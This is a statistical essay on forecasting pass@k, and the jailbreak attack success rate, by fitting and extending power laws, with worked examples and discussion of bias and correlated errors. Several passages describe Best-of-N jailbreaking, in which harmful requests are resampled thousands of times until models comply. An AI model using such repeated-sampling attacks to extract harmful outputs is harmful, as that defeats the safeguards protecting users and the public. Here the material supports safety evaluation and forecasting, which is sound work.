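# Extrapolating pass@k Curves with Fitted Power Laws: Bias and Variance

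## What a pass@k curve measures and what determines its shape

Pass@k is the share of a benchmark's problems that a language model solves when it may try each problem k times and a single success is enough. The measure comes from research on code generation, where a program either passes its unit tests or fails them, and researchers now also use it for mathematics and formal proofs. In AI safety, when the problems are harmful requests and success means that the model complied, the same quantity is called the attack success rate at k. A pass@k curve plots this quantity, under either name, against k.

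Pass@k can rise substantially as the number of attempts grows. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had the small model Gemma-2B attempt competitive programming problems 10,000 times each. It solved 0.02% of them with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250.

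People want to estimate pass@k at values of k that would take too much compute to measure. The usual method is to fit a power law to the measured part of the curve and extrapolate. Whether this works depends on what determines the curve's shape, which at large k is the number of problems the model almost never solves.

### One problem, and the average over problems

An attempt is one independent sample from the model on one problem, which a checker marks as a success or a failure. The per-problem success rate p_i is the probability that a single attempt at problem i succeeds. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so the chance of at least one success on that problem is

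1 − (1 − p_i)^k.

Pass@k for a benchmark of m problems is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the m problems. Brown and colleagues call this average "coverage". The failure rate R(k) is 1 minus pass@k, which is the average probability that all k attempts fail.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems that the paper's model, Codex-12B, solves in a single sample with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A benchmark of just these three problems would have the following curve.

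| Success rate of one attempt | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 | 0.993 |
| Average (pass@k) | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 | 0.998 |
| Failure rate R(k) | 0.642 | 0.369 | 0.202 | 0.002 |

By k = 100, the two easier problems are almost always solved, and nearly all of the remaining failure rate comes from the third. Averaging the success rates before applying the one-problem formula gives the wrong result. The average is 0.358, which the formula turns into a prediction of 0.988 at k = 10, where the true value is 0.631. The average success rate is a poor guide to the benchmark's curve beyond k = 1, because the curve's shape there depends mostly on how the problems' success rates are spread around that average.

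All of this assumes that attempts at a problem are independent and share one fixed success rate. Fresh samples from a frozen model with a fixed prompt meet this assumption as long as the rest of the setup stays the same. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, stress that changing the resource limit, answer parser or scorer changes p_i. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, also affects p_i. Chen and colleagues found that, for one of their models, a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. A curve that uses the best temperature at each k therefore mixes several sets of success rates, so the formula above does not describe it.

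The assumption also rules out any method that learns from its own failures. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists self-reflection, code repair guided by execution feedback, and adaptive jailbreak prompting (rewriting an attack based on earlier refusals) as excluded cases. This limits the formula's use in safety work, because an attacker who reads each refusal before trying again may well do better than it predicts.

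### Estimating the curve from n attempts

An evaluator never sees p_i, only the number of successes s_i in n attempts. One option is to make exactly k attempts at each problem and report the share of problems with a success, but Chen and colleagues warn that this can have high variance. Their alternative, now standard, is to make n ≥ k attempts (200 in their own experiments, for k up to 100) and compute for each problem

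1 − C(n − s_i, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. The estimate for the benchmark is the average over problems.

Suppose one of n = 4 attempts at a problem succeeded. The attempts form six pairs, three of which don't contain the success, so the estimate at k = 2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The same attempts give 0.25 at k = 1, 0.75 at k = 3 and 1 at k = 4.

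The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated evaluations equals the true value. Any group of k independent attempts contains a success with probability exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k, and averaging over many groups does not change that expectation, even if the groups overlap. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* proves unbiasedness by summing over the possible values of s_i, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the estimator's variance by interpreting it in terms of random groups of k attempts.

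A more obvious approach is to put the observed frequency s_i/n into the one-problem formula, which in the example gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375 instead of 0.5. This amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so a pair may be the same failed attempt counted twice. Chen and colleagues show that this approach consistently underestimates pass@k, and that some of the gap remains even when n is more than five times k.

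The unbiased estimator is defined only for k ≤ n, where n is the number of attempts per problem. Four attempts contain no group of five, for example, so C(4, 5) is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Adding problems to the benchmark does not remove this limit. Estimating pass@K for K > n requires an assumption about the shape of the curve.

### Why anyone wants the curve at large k

Part of the reason is money, and Brown and colleagues stopped at 250 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Lite to limit costs. At the 2024 prices they list, 10,000 attempts at each of its 300 issues would have cost about $21,600 with the DeepSeek model and $510,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They made 10,000 attempts per problem on four other benchmarks, which is why much later work on forecasting reuses their data.

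The other reason is that deployed models are sampled at very large k. Kazdan and colleagues point to providers with hundreds of millions of daily users, and to regulators who want to prevent harms that a small test would miss. Suppose a harmful request succeeds once in a million attempts. A test with 100 attempts has about one chance in 10,000 of catching it, while a billion attempts across a user base would produce about a thousand successes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses the same problem by forecasting how risks grow with the scale of deployment. A single attacker who resends one request thousands of times is also sampling at large k. On the capabilities side, developers doing reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can use a forecast to estimate how many samples a hard problem needs before at least one is likely to be correct.

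### Why the average falls more slowly than its parts

On any one problem, each further attempt multiplies the probability of total failure by 1 − p_i. That is exponential decay, and it takes about 1/p_i attempts to bring the probability down to 37%. The benchmark's failure rate is an average of such terms:

R(k) = (1/m) · Σ (1 − p_i)^k.

At a given k, problems with success rates well above 1/k contribute almost nothing to this sum, and problems with success rates well below 1/k still count almost in full. So R(k) is roughly the share of problems whose success rate is below 1/k. As k grows, harder problems make up more of the sum, and their terms decay more slowly, so an average of exponentials can fall much more slowly than an exponential.

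In the simplest example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The failure rate is then the integral of (1 − p)^k over that range, which equals 1/(k + 1), so it is 1/10 at k = 9 and 1/100 at k = 99. If every problem instead has a success rate of 0.5, pass@1 is the same, but the failure rate is about 0.002 at k = 9 and about 10^(−30) at k = 99. With the even spread, 1% of problems have success rates below 0.01, and those problems keep the average failure rate from falling as fast.

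For large k, 1/(k + 1) is practically 1/k, which is a power law: a quantity proportional to k raised to a fixed power, and a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when this happens in general. Suppose that the density of success rates (how thickly problems lie around each value of p) behaves near zero like c·p^(α−1), for constants c and α. Then at large k

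R(k) ≈ c·Γ(α)·k^(−α),

where Γ(α), the gamma function, is just a number once α is known. The exponent α is the tail exponent, the slope (without its sign) that the curve of R(k) approaches on logarithmic axes. The even spread has constant density, so α = 1. The proof is the rough argument above made exact. Success rates well above 1/k contribute next to nothing. Below that, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and the substitution u = kp pulls a factor k^(−α) out of the integral.

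They also prove the converse, under mild regularity conditions. If the curve follows a power law at large k, the density near zero must have this form, with the same exponent. Their theorems are about −ln pass@k, the quantity people usually plot, but this nearly equals R(k) when R(k) is small.

Levi's *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived the same large-k form from a particular distribution. It assumes that failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family on the range from 0 to 1, and obtains a failure rate that falls as k^(−β), where β is the tail exponent called α here. Fitting the model to the curves of Brown and colleagues gave typical values around 0.35. An exponent below 1 means that the density of problems rises without limit as the success probability approaches zero, so very hard problems are plentiful. Halving the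 failure rate takes about seven times as many attempts when α = 0.35, compared with twice as many when α = 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark and 159 harmful prompts. They report that each problem's failure rate falls exponentially, while the average mostly follows a power law. The exponential result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they computed each problem's curve from its success count with the estimator described above, which gives a nearly exponential curve for any count when k is well below n. Levi showed that a different model can also imitate the aggregate curves at large k. In that model, every problem has the same success rate, but attempts are correlated, so each new one adds less than the one before. The aggregate curve alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The better reason to prefer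 a spread of success rates is that fresh samples are independent and measured success rates differ enormously from problem to problem.

Llama 3 8B Instruct is an exception that supports this explanation. In jailbreaking data from Hughes and colleagues, its failure rate fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that attacks on this model succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget. No nearly impossible prompts kept its average failure rate up.

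The theorem assumes a smooth distribution with no cluster of problems at exactly p = 0, and real benchmarks can violate both conditions. If some problems are impossible, R(k) levels off at their share of the benchmark. In the data of Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct falls short of 100% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because one reference answer is wrong. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Singh and Singh count 87 of 140 problems that the same model never solved in 10,000 attempts each. Those 87 might be impossible or might have success rates of one in a million, and it is barely possible to tell which from the data. If a finite benchmark has no impossible problems, R(k) eventually falls exponentially, faster than any power law, because only the hardest problem still contributes noticeably to it. A claim that a measured curve follows a power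 law therefore applies to some range of k, or to the larger population from which the problems came.

### Bias and variance of a forecast

If we ran the same evaluation many times, with n new attempts at each of the same m problems, and forecast pass@K from each run, the forecasts would differ. Their bias is the average forecast minus the true pass@K. Their variance is the average squared difference between a forecast and the average forecast. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Kazdan and colleagues use it to score forecasting methods against pass@K values computed from 10,000 attempts per problem.

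The two estimators from the four-attempt example show why it is useful to consider bias and variance separately. Let the true success rate be 0.25, so that the true pass@2 is 0.4375. The unbiased estimator has a variance of 0.111. The shortcut with the observed frequency has a bias of −0.047 and a smaller variance, 0.092. On a single problem, the shortcut has a smaller typical error (the square root of the mean squared error), 0.31 against 0.33. Averaging over 100 such problems divides both variances by 100 but leaves the bias unchanged, so the typical error becomes 0.033 for the unbiased estimator and 0.056 for the shortcut.

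## How a power law is fitted and extended

According to Kazdan and colleagues, the most common way to extrapolate pass@k is to fit a straight line to the measured curve on logarithmic axes and read off its value at K. This takes a few lines of code, but it requires several choices that papers often describe only in an appendix. The most important is the formula, because at least three different formulas are called a "power law" and their forecasts can differ widely.

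### The procedure

The first step is to estimate pass@k for every k from 1 to n, using the unbiased estimator on n attempts at each problem. These estimates all come from the same attempts, so an unlucky evaluation shifts many of them together.

Next comes a formula that becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes. The usual one is

−ln pass@k = a·k^(−γ),

where a and γ are positive numbers to estimate. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

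ln(−ln pass@k) = ln a − γ·ln k,

so a plot of ln(−ln pass@k) against ln k is a straight line that falls with slope γ. Both numbers have a plain meaning. Setting k = 1 shows that the formula puts pass@1 at e^(−a). The fitted exponent γ determines how expensive further progress is: halving −ln pass@k takes 2^(1/γ) times as many attempts, which is 4 times as many if γ = 0.5 and 32 times as many if γ = 0.2.

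The forecaster then picks the fitting range, the values of k included in the fit. Kazdan and colleagues describe a fit to every k from 1 to n. With n = 100, 90 of the 100 points lie above k = 10, in the right-hand half of the logarithmic axis, and they mostly determine the line. To avoid this, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used logarithmically spaced values of k in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They also ignored the first five points. Brown and colleagues spaced 40 points evenly on a logarithmic scale up to 10,000 and removed duplicates.

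The fourth step is the regression, which finds the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Three groups fitted the same formula but measured the errors on different scales. Brown and colleagues used pass@k itself, Schaeffer and colleagues used −ln pass@k for their published tables of exponents, and Hughes and colleagues used ln(−ln pass@k), the quantity on the vertical axis of the straight-line plot. On that last scale, an error of one percentage point in pass@k moves a point by about 0.03 when pass@k is 0.5 and by about 0.2 when it is 0.95, so small errors near the top of the curve strongly affect the fitted line. A fit on this scale cannot include a point where the estimated pass@k is exactly 1, because −ln 1 is zero and zero has no logarithm.

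Finally, the forecaster puts K into the fitted formula, which gives pass@K = exp(−a·K^(−γ)). This works for any K, and a forecast for a million attempts takes no more work than one for 200. However, the result doesn't show whether K is too far from the data.

### Three formulas that share a name

The formulas that people call a power law for pass@k are:

- the negative-log form, −ln pass@k = a·k^(−γ)
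- the failure-rate form, R(k) = A·k^(−γ)
- the success-rate form, pass@k = C·k^γ

Brown et al. and Hughes et al. both fitted the negative-log form. Brown et al. write it as log c ≈ a·k^b, where c is coverage and a and b are both negative. They took this form from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which had found that the average log pass rate on coding problems follows a power law in training compute. They had no derivation for repeated sampling, and the theory linking the exponent to the spread of success rates came later.

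That theory leads most directly to the failure-rate form. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper about getting more correct answers from a fixed budget of attempts, states the large-k law in that form, as do Singh and Singh.

The negative-log form and the failure-rate form agree when pass@k is near 1. Since pass@k = 1 − R(k), the logarithm expands as

−ln pass@k = R + R²/2 + R³/3 + …,

and when R is small, everything after the first term is negligible. At pass@k = 0.99, R is 0.01 and −ln pass@k is 0.01005. At pass@k = 0.9 the two differ by 5%, and at 0.5 they differ by 39%. At pass@k = 0.01, R is 0.99 while −ln pass@k is 4.6. So a theorem about large k covers both forms, but a fit to the early part of a hard benchmark's curve, where pass@k is still low, will give very different lines.

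The success-rate form suits small k. While success remains unlikely on every problem, doubling the number of attempts nearly doubles pass@k, so the curve follows C·k^γ with γ close to 1. This cannot continue, because C·k^γ grows without limit and pass@k cannot exceed 1. The negative-log form always stays between 0 and 1. The failure-rate form never exceeds 1, but extending it from a fit at large k to smaller k can give negative values of pass@k.

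Kazdan and colleagues criticise log-log regression and cite Brown and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues as users of it. However, the regression equation they print is the success-rate form, in which −log pass@k itself, rather than its logarithm, is a linear function of log k. They also report that the regression often predicted pass rates above 1, which they reduced to 1 before computing errors. The two earlier papers fitted the negative-log form, which cannot predict a pass rate above 1 for any positive a, so these forecasts did not come from that form. The log-log regression results of Kazdan and colleagues are therefore good evidence against the success-rate form but much weaker evidence about the negative-log form.

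### One curve, three forecasts

Suppose that the success rates on a very large benchmark follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution, whose density is 99·(1 − p)^98. The average success rate is 1%, and half of the problems have success rates below 0.7%. The failure rate is the average of (1 − p)^k over this distribution:

R(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k · 99·(1 − p)^98 dp = 99/(99 + k),

with p running from 0 to 1. So pass@k = k/(99 + k) exactly, and the true value at k = 1,000 is 0.91. At large k the failure rate is nearly 99/k, so the tail exponent is 1.

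The exact values at k = 1 and k = 10 are 0.01 and 0.0917, and each form can be fitted as a line through these two points. Exact values contain no sampling noise, and the line through two points is the same whatever weights or error scale are used, so any error in the forecast must come from the formula.

For the negative-log form, −ln pass@k is 4.605 at k = 1 and 2.389 at k = 10, so the fitted power law multiplies it by 0.519 for each tenfold increase in k. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 2.389 × 0.519² ≈ 0.643 at k = 1,000, which gives a pass@1000 of e^(−0.643) ≈ 0.53. The failure-rate form starts from R(1) = 0.99 and R(10) = 0.908, a fall of only 8% per tenfold increase, and gives a pass@1000 of 0.24. The success-rate form multiplies pass@k by 9.17 for each tenfold increase and gives a pass@1000 of 7.7.

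| | Exponent γ | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pass@k | (tail: 1) | 0.010 | 0.092 | 0.503 | 0.910 | 0.990 |
| Negative-log form | 0.285 | 0.010 | 0.092 | 0.290 | 0.526 | 0.716 |
| Failure-rate form | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 0.236 | 0.299 |
| Success-rate form | 0.963 | 0.010 | 0.092 | 0.842 | 7.72 | 70.8 |

None of the three forecasts is close at k = 1,000, because the true curve bends on all three sets of axes. Among the forecasts that are possible, the negative-log form's is the closest, but it is still 38 percentage points too low.

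Values of γ from different forms are not comparable. In the table, the same two points give exponents of 0.285, 0.037 and 0.963, depending on the form. The value 0.963 is close to the tail exponent of 1 only by coincidence, because it measures how fast successes accumulate at the start of the curve, while the tail exponent measures how fast failures disappear at the end.

Capping forecasts at 1 can make a poor formula look accurate. The success-rate form passes 1 at about 120 attempts, so its capped forecast for k = 1,000 is exactly 1. That is only 9 percentage points from the true value, so the formula that was worst before capping now has the best score. Guessing 1 without any data would have done equally well. A low error at a K where nearly every problem is solved is therefore weak evidence for a method that needs the cap.

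The negative-log and failure-rate forms nearly agree when the fit uses later points. Lines through the exact values at k = 1,000 and 10,000, extended to 100,000, give a failure rate of 0.00103 with the negative-log form and 0.00107 with the failure-rate form, against a true 0.00099. The success-rate form still fails, because it forecasts a pass@k of 1.08, which is above the maximum of 1. Someone who can run 10,000 attempts per problem already knows that pass@k is 99% at k = 10,000, and may have little need for the forecast.

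Some researchers add a parameter so that the formula can bend. The Beta(1, 99) curve happens to be an exact power law in k + 99 rather than in k, since R(k) = 99·(k + 99)^(−1). *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, puts such a shift into the negative-log form:

pass@k = exp(−a·(k + k₀)^(−b)).

A positive k₀ flattens the start of the line on logarithmic axes, and a negative one steepens it. According to the paper, the unshifted power law overestimates pass@k at small k, and the shifted version had the lowest mean squared error across groups of problems of different difficulty. The paper describes b as an effective slope over the measured range, which matches the tail exponent only in the limit of large k. The same applies to every fitted exponent γ, including those from plain line fits.

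### Fits to whole measured curves

Brown and colleagues, whose fits made power laws popular for pass@k, were describing complete coverage curves rather than forecasting. They fitted the negative-log form to curves that ran all the way to 10,000 attempts, using a standard curve-fitting routine from SciPy, and measured the gap between fit and curve at 100 points evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Most curves followed the formula well. The clearest exception was Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of 130 mathematics problems written in a formal language so that a proof checker can verify solutions. They describe the laws as less exact than the scaling laws for training and as "encouraging early evidence", which seems fair. Matching a smooth rising curve over its full length is a fairly easy test for a two-parameter formula, because the fit already uses the values it has to match.

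The fitted curve can have large relative errors even within the measured range. Schaeffer and colleagues later published values of a and γ for seven models of the Pythia family, a series of small open models, on the same 128 MATH problems. Their values for Pythia-160M, a = 6.591 and γ = 0.280, imply a pass@k of 0.14% at one attempt and 61% at 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues measured 0.27% and 57%, so the fit gives about half the measured value at one attempt and is 4 percentage points too high at 10,000.

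Brown and colleagues also noticed that the curves of different models from one family look like the same S-shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic k-axis. If the curves followed the negative-log form, a sideways shift would change a but not γ. However, the exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the Pythia models rise steadily from 0.194 for the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 0.370 for the largest (12 billion). Both observations can be roughly right if the shared shape departs from the negative-log form, since the fitted exponent then depends on which part of the curve each model's measurements cover. For instance, the curve k/(999 + k) is the earlier example shifted sideways by a factor of about ten, and a negative-log fit through its values at k = 1 and 10 has an exponent of 0.175 instead of 0.285. A difference in γ between two models is therefore poor evidence that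 one of them gains more from extra attempts in the long run.

### The best-known forecasting record

In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues tested actual forecasts. They had made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests with text inputs, and up to 7,200 attempts with image and audio inputs, on models that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those models are long out of date, but people still usually cite this test for the claim that power laws predict attack success rates.

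They resampled the recorded attempts for each request by drawing them in random order until they reached a success. Repeating this 100 times gave 100 simulated runs of the whole evaluation, which they call trajectories. They fitted a negative-log line to each trajectory for k up to 1,000, again leaving out the first five points, and extended it to 10,000 attempts for text or 7,200 for images and audio. They then averaged the 100 forecasts and used their standard deviation for the error bars, which don't include any error that the recorded attempts share.

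The average forecast error was 4.4 percentage points for text, or about seven of the 159 requests. It was 6.3 points for images, 2.5 for audio, and 4.6 across all models and input types. Forecasts were accurate when the final success rate was fairly low, as with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with image inputs, but were consistently too low when the final rate was high.

The line fits' error of 4.4 points was roughly a third of the error from assuming that the curves stayed flat between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, so the lines did help predict the next factor of ten. The values of a and γ that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to six of the text models imply an average rise of about 14 points over that range, from 7 points for the model they list as Claude 3.5 Opus to 22 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Extrapolating from a safety test to a deployed product is a much longer step, because k may be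 millions of times larger than n.

Measuring error in percentage points also makes forecasts near the top of the curve look too accurate. If 95% of requests eventually succeed and the forecast is 90%, the error is 5 points, but the forecast implies that the model still refuses 10% of requests, twice the actual share. For a safety team, consistent underestimation is worse than overestimation, and here it occurred on the models that were easiest to break.

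The measured final success rates used as the truth were probably somewhat too low for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Both models' rates seemed to level off at large k, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to human graders rejecting some responses that the automatic classifier had counted as successes. Attempts at those requests had already stopped, so the requests were recorded as failures although more attempts might have succeeded. If the true rates were higher, any underestimates would be larger than they appeared.

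Stopping early also affects the start of the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that attempts at a request came in batches of 60 and ended with the first success, or at the limit if there was none. If a record contains T attempts and only the last one succeeded, a random reordering puts that success among the first k attempts with probability k/T. Averaged over all possible records, this estimate is higher than the true chance of success within k attempts when k is small. For a request with a true success rate of 0.001, the expected estimate at k = 1 is about 0.007, or about 0.003 if the records keep each batch of 60 whole. Inflated values at small k make the fitted line flatter and the forecast lower. The errors that Hughes and colleagues found were also underestimates, and they tried a modified resampling method to reduce them. Making the same number of attempts at every request, whether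 or not an early one succeeds, and using the unbiased estimator would avoid this problem.

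## Why points on one curve share their errors

Ordinary linear regression assumes that the random errors of different points are unrelated and have the same typical size. The points on a pass@k curve violate both assumptions, even if an evaluator makes the same number of attempts at every problem and uses the unbiased estimator. Their errors are related because all the points are calculated from the same attempts, and the errors also differ greatly in size.

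### One count per problem

The unbiased estimate for a problem depends on only one measured number, its success count s_i, because the evaluator chooses n and k. If a problem has 3 successes in 100 attempts, its estimates for every k from 1 to 100 are all calculated from that 3.

The estimates at different k are computed from overlapping groups of the same attempts. With n = 100, each attempt belongs to 10% of the groups of 10 and 20% of the groups of 20, so one lucky success raises the estimates at both k = 10 and k = 20.

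The curve for a whole benchmark depends only on how many problems had no successes, how many had one, and so on up to n. An evaluation with 20 problems and 1,000 attempts at each gives a curve of 1,000 points, all from the same 20 counts. Computing pass@k at more values of k adds points to the curve but no new information.

The estimate at one k does not fully determine the estimate at another, though. For example, a benchmark might have two problems with two attempts at each. If each problem has one success, the estimated pass@k is 0.5 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2. If one problem has two successes and the other has none, the estimate is 0.5 at both values of k.

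### How closely two points are related

Kazdan and colleagues prove two results about a single problem in an appendix on the pitfalls of linear regression. Lemma 2 is about dependence. Write g(k) for the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures, so that the estimate at k is 1 − g(k). Once a group holds k failures, n − k attempts remain, and n − s − k of those are failures. So

g(k + 1) = g(k) · (n − s − k)/(n − k).

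Repeating this step converts the estimate at any l into the estimate at any larger k. By the lemma, an invertible function links the two estimates for a problem with at least one success and one failure. Kazdan and colleagues add that any one estimate therefore determines all the others.

That is true in one direction only, as the possible results of three attempts show.

| Successes in 3 attempts | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
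|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each estimate for a problem determines the estimates at larger k, but it determines those at smaller k only if it is below 1. An estimate equals 1 whenever k exceeds the number of failures. With three samples, for example, one success and two successes both give 1 at k = 3, so that estimate doesn't determine the one at k = 1. The regression's assumption of independence still fails, because the estimate at k = 1 determines the problem's entire curve.

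The smallest possible case shows how strong the correlation can be. With n = 2 attempts and a success rate of p = 0.1, both attempts fail with probability 0.81, making the estimates at k = 1 and k = 2 both 0. Exactly one succeeds with probability 0.18, making the estimates 0.5 and 1. Both succeed with probability 0.01, making both estimates 1. The estimates average 0.1 and 0.19, which are the true values, and their standard deviations are 0.212 and 0.392. Their covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages, 0.100 − 0.019 = 0.081. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of about 0.97. Averaging over many problems with this success rate makes both errors smaller but leaves their correlation at 0.97.

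For larger n, the argument that *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* uses for the variance at one k, counting the attempts that two random groups share, also works for groups of different sizes k ≤ l:

Cov = Σ h(r) · [(1 − p)^(k + l − r) − (1 − p)^(k + l)],

where the sum runs over r, the number of attempts the two groups share, and h(r) = C(k, r)·C(n − k, l − r)/C(n, l) is the probability of sharing exactly r. Two such groups contain k + l − r different attempts, which explains the first power. Groups with nothing in common contribute zero.

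For the estimates at k = 1 and k = n, the squared correlation simplifies to the probability of exactly one success divided by the probability of at least one, which is 0.18/0.19 in the example. On a very hard problem, a set of n samples with any successes usually has exactly one, so the two estimates rise together. When several successes are common, the estimate at k = 1 varies with their number while the estimate at k = n stays at 1, which lowers the correlation. With n = 100 and p = 0.01, the correlation is 0.76.

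Lemma 3 is about unequal variances. For one problem, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n at k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) at k = n. With n = 100 and p = 0.01, the standard deviations are about 0.01 and 0.48. At k = 1, the estimate is an average over 100 attempts, so one extra success moves it by 0.01. At k = 100, there is one group of 100 attempts, so the estimate is either 0 or 1.

The lemma compares errors in pass@k itself, but line fits often use ln(−ln pass@k). On that scale, a small error in an estimate near P becomes 1/(P·(−ln P)) times as large. The next table shows errors on both scales for the earlier example with success rates from a Beta(1, 99) distribution. It assumes that each evaluation draws 100 new problems from that distribution and makes 100 attempts at each.

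| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass@k | 0.010 | 0.092 | 0.503 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.0014 | 0.0119 | 0.0500 |
| Standard deviation of ln(−ln estimate), approximate | 0.030 | 0.054 | 0.145 |
| Correlation with the estimate at k = 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The largest standard deviation is 36 times the smallest for pass@k, but only about 5 times on the logarithmic scale. The problem that Lemma 3 describes therefore still affects a fit in the negative-log form, but less than the lemma's comparison suggests.

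### What shared errors do to a line fit

Dependence and unequal variances, the first reasons Kazdan and colleagues list for why line fits forecast poorly, do not by themselves bias a linear regression. The height of the fitted line at K is a weighted sum of the heights of the points, and in ordinary regression the weights depend only on the values of k. If every point is right on average, so is the weighted sum, however strongly the points are correlated. Bias comes from the later items on their list, which concern curves that are not straight over the fitting range.

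When errors are dependent and have unequal variances, ordinary regression gives the wrong standard error. It also wastes information by giving noisy points as much weight as precise ones, which weighted regression can partly correct.

The usual formula for the standard error counts every point as new evidence. If a forecaster computes 4,000 points instead of 40 from the same counts, and the scatter around the line stays the same, the reported standard error falls by a factor of about ten, even though nobody has run the model again.

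Second, the formula estimates the size of the errors from that scatter, and a shared error produces no scatter. Suppose a benchmark contains slightly easy problems, so that −ln pass@k comes out 10% too low at every k. On logarithmic axes, every point moves down by the same distance. The slope and the residuals (the gaps between the points and the line) don't change, but a forecast that should have been 0.53 becomes 0.56.

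Estimated pass@k curves look smooth even when they are badly wrong. The step formula for g(k) implies that a problem's estimate never falls as k grows, and that each rise is at most as large as the one before. The average over problems has the same two properties. So a curve estimated from a handful of attempts rises and flattens as smoothly as one from thousands, without the jaggedness that usually indicates noisy data.

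This is why a high R², the share of the points' variation that the line accounts for, is weak evidence for a forecast. According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), an R² close to one is no evidence that the fitted model would be likely to produce the data. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) notes that distributions very different from a power law can also give a high R², so it rarely reveals that a formula is wrong. The same paper found that regression on cumulative distributions estimated exponents more accurately than regression on a histogram, but that the reported error was "typically a gross underestimate". Neighbouring points on a cumulative distribution share most of their data, much as they do on a pass@k curve.

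Epidemiologists have measured how far off such error estimates can be. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of measurement noise. They fitted the same model to weekly new cases and to the running total of cases. Both fits estimated the basic reproduction number (how many people one case infects when nobody is immune) with little bias. But with running totals, the 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. A review of published Ebola models, *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, found that the median interval was about 85% narrower for models fitted to running totals, although this compares only 16 estimates from different papers. Treating shared errors as separate makes intervals too narrow for pass@k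 as well, but the 25% figure shouldn't be applied there, because the epidemic model also ignored chance in the spread of the disease, which made its intervals narrower still.

### The variance of a two-point forecast

A line through two points is simple enough to calculate the forecast's variance exactly. Let y₁ and y₂ be the heights of the points at k₁ and k₂ on the fitting scale, for example ln(−ln pass@k). The horizontal axis is ln k. Extending the line to K gives

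ŷ(K) = y₂ + w·(y₂ − y₁) = (1 + w)·y₂ − w·y₁, with w = ln(K/k₂)/ln(k₂/k₁).

The multiplier w is the length of the extrapolation divided by the length of the fitting range, both on the logarithmic axis. Going from points at 1 and 10 to K = 1,000 gives w = 2, and going to a million gives w = 5. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two heights and ρ is their correlation, then

Var ŷ(K) = (1 + w)²·σ₂² + w²·σ₁² − 2w(1 + w)·ρ·σ₁·σ₂.

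Suppose both heights have the same standard deviation σ and w = 2. With independent errors, the variance is 9σ² + 4σ² = 13σ², so the forecast has 3.6 times the standard deviation of a single point. With perfectly correlated errors, the last term removes 12σ² and leaves σ². An error that both points share enters the forecast unchanged, and only the difference between their errors is multiplied. For given σ₁ and σ₂, a positive correlation therefore makes a two-point forecast less variable. The correlation is harmful when a forecaster uses residuals to judge accuracy, and a line through two points has no residuals.

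In the Beta(1, 99) example, the errors at k = 1 and k = 10 have standard deviations of 0.030 and 0.054 and a correlation of 0.99. For a forecast at K = 1,000, where w = 2, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.10, or about 10% uncertainty in −ln pass@K. That is 3.5 percentage points around the forecast of 0.53. Treating the errors as independent would give 5.9 points. At K = 1,000,000, the uncertainty in −ln pass@K grows to about 18%.

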